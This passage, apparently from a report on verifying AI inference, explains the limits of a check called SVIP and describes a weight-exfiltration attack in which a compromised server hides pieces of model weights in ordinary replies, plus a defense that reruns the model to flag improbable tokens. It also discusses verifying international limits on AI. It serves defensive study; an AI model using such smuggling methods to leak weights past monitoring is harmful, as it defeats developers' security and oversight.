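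SVIP does not protect against the theft of weights through a model's answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, study an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. The right model still processes every prompt, so SVIP's check would pass. Their defense reruns the model on the replies with the same seed and looks for tokens the model was unlikely to choose. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. SVIP also would not help find someone running stolen weights, because the check requires that person to cooperate by returning the vector.

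Agreements between countries or developers to limit AI would require checks on whole workloads. Anthropic says that proofs of inference "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast AI advances. Proofs and repeated runs can confirm that declared work used the declared model, but they can't reveal a training run on undeclared chips. SVIP covers even less, since it checks only the prompts that a user sends. An inspector would first need a complete account of the chips and what each was doing.
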